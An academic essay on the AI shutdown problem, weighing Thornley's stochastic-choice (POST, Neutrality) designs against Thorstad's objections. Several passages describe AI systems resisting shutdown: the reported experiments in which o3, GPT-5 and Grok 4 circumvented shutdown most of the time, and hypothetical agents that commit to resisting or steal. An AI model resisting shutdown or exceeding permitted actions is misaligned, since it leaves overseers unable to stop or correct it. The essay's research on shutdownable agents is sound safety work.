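Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained simple agents to behave this way. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button that delayed shutdown. In one grid, an episode lasted four steps, or eight if the agent pressed the button. Each agent played the same grid several times in a series and earned less for repeating a length that it had already chosen often. For a coin of value c, the reward was

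λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current episode, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most it could collect in an episode of this length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the long version in both of its first two episodes. In the third, a long episode pays 0.9 times the basic reward c/m and a short one pays 1/0.9, or about 1.11 times. The agent can't tell which episode it is in, so its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random and collect as much as it can in either case. The agents learned to do roughly this, and needed only slightly more training to collect coins effectively than agents with an ordinary reward.

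Choosing at random would be dangerous if it meant resisting shutdown half the time. Thornley replies that agents in the real world can never be certain when they will shut down, so each of their actions leaves some chance of every length. What matters is whether they will pay to change those chances. In Thornley's example, an agent cares only about paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one:

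| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Early shutdown | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 0 paperclips |
| Late shutdown | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips |

Resisting shutdown gives an average of 1.8 paperclips and allowing it gives 1.2, so an agent that maximised the average would resist. But whatever time shutdown happens, allowing it gives one more paperclip than resisting. An agent with the property Thornley calls Neutrality won't give up paperclips to shift probability between shutdown times, so it allows shutdown.

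To get from POST to Neutrality, Thornley assumes that an agent with no preference between some lotteries won't pay to change their odds. For example, if you have no favourite among the ice creams on a prize wheel, you won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel. But someone with a taste for mixtures could have a preferential gap between vanilla and mint and still pay to turn a 90% chance of vanilla into an even chance of each. A similar agent might have no preference between early and late shutdown, but pay to bring the chance of early shutdown closer to 50%. So the human taste for mixtures would undermine this proposal. Better Chances rules out that taste, even in an agent with a preferential gap. In a footnote, Thornley uses a generalised version of the principle to argue that moving probability between shutdown times makes a lottery neither better nor worse.

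### Thornley's agents can violate Better Chances

Neutrality doesn't settle every choice, so Thornley adds further conditions and derives a stronger property, Neutrality+. An agent with this property works out its expected utility for each possible shutdown time, then adds the results without weighting them by how likely each time is. It behaves as you might if you were certain that nothing you did could affect when you would die. It would still make long-term investments, but it wouldn't try to resist shutdown.

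Thornley points out that neutral agents violate independence. Agents with Neutrality+ can also violate Better Chances, as an invented example shows. Suppose such an agent earns money for its user and values a dollar equally whenever it shuts down:

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Value to the agent | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% chance, earns $11 | 10% chance, earns $0 | 11 | $9.90 |
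| Y | 10% chance, earns $0 | 90% chance, earns $10 | 10 | $9.00 |
| Even mixture of X and Y | 50% chance, earns $9.90 on average | 50% chance, earns $9 on average | 18.9 | $9.45 |

The agent prefers X to Y, but prefers an even mixture of the two to either one alone. In the mixture, early shutdown usually comes with X's $11 and late shutdown usually comes with Y's $10, so the average payoff is high for both shutdown times. This preference violates the original form of Better Chances, which covers all lotteries. If Thornley is right that agents with Neutrality+ would be useful, then minimally sensible action can't always require Better Chances.

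Because of this violation, the agent would also pay for a device that tossed a coin and committed it to X or Y, although choosing X would earn its user more. Thornley discusses a related problem in which an agent builds a robot in advance to resist shutdown if a coin lands heads. He expects this to be rare because such commitments use up resources, and because an agent that doesn't care about early shutdown will often choose a method that takes few resources and is easy for people to notice. But the agent in the example above sees a large gain from committing itself, so having to give up a few resources wouldn't deter it.

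Neutral agents can also be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 legally or steal $2, and it earns a further $100 if it avoids early shutdown. It has a 99% chance of avoiding early shutdown if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Working therefore earns about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but stealing earns a dollar more whether shutdown comes early or late, so the agent steals. Thornley replies that people could then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law, because it wouldn't resist.

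A different model of the shutdown problem also leads to incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a game between a person and an AI assistant. It requires that blocking shutdown always be a dominated choice when the assistant should shut down, and that causing shutdown always be a dominated choice when it shouldn't.

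### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts Better Chances for the sake of argument and disputes other parts of the case. Thorstad calls the principle Monotonicity and states it in a weaker form, in which an agent that likes X at least as much as Y must like a higher chance of X at least as much as a lower one.

That version is too weak to prove the theorem. An agent that judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome is a counterexample. If the worst outcome after a press is worse than the worst outcome without one, the agent prefers U to P. But as long as each of the three actions leaves some chance of a press, they all have the same worst outcome, so the agent is indifferent among them. It satisfies Thorstad's version of the six conditions without reliably choosing Prevent. Thornley's strict version rules this agent out. The agent would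 also be a poor assistant, since it would usually be indifferent between a 1% and a 99% chance of disaster. Thorstad's objections don't depend on which version of the conditions is used.

Thorstad's main objection is that the theorem leaves out requests to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than not eat it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to shut down when asked.

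A request could have this effect in two ways. First, it could change the agent's beliefs by warning it that something terrible may happen if it continues. An agent that wants to avoid this will then prefer that the button be pressed. This preference is compatible with all six conditions, and the theorem then implies that the agent will choose Cause. Second, the agent might care about respecting the request itself. It would then prefer obeying the request to ignoring it, even if everything afterwards were the same, and so violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

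Both possibilities depend on what the agent cares about. If an agent wants only paperclips, a warning that people are in danger gives it no reason to stop, and the agent may learn from the warning only that someone is about to press the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects agents to be this indifferent to people needs to argue for it, and that the difficulty of making agents always do what we want doesn't show that they would ignore an urgent warning of catastrophe. This is a fair objection to using the theorem as evidence that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, but a weaker one to using it as Thornley does, to look for designs that stay safe even if an agent's goals turn out badly.

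In experiments, asking language models to allow shutdown reduces their resistance but doesn't always end it. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, a later paper on the POST proposal, notes that leading models have resisted shutdown in several artificial settings. Thorstad discusses one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to comply. Nothing harmful would have happened if the models had kept running, so these results are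 little evidence about the catastrophes that concern Thorstad. They suggest that some of the resistance came from unclear instructions rather than a settled preference against shutdown.

Thorstad also argues that POST makes agents less useful. A neutral agent reasons like someone who refuses to pay taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. In a grid where a longer game lets the agent collect more coins, an ordinary agent learns to extend the game, while an agent with POST does so only about half the time. The loss can be as large as we like, because we can add more coins to the longer game.

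Thornley responds to a similar comparison by saying that you should pay a shady character to protect your car because you prefer losing $10 to finding your windscreen smashed. A neutral agent has no corresponding preference between a long run and a short one, so by its own standards it isn't making a mistake. This defends the agent's rationality, but its user still loses the coins, and in the example of working or stealing loses about $97 on average. Whether that loss is too large depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training, and on how much harm they could do if they did.
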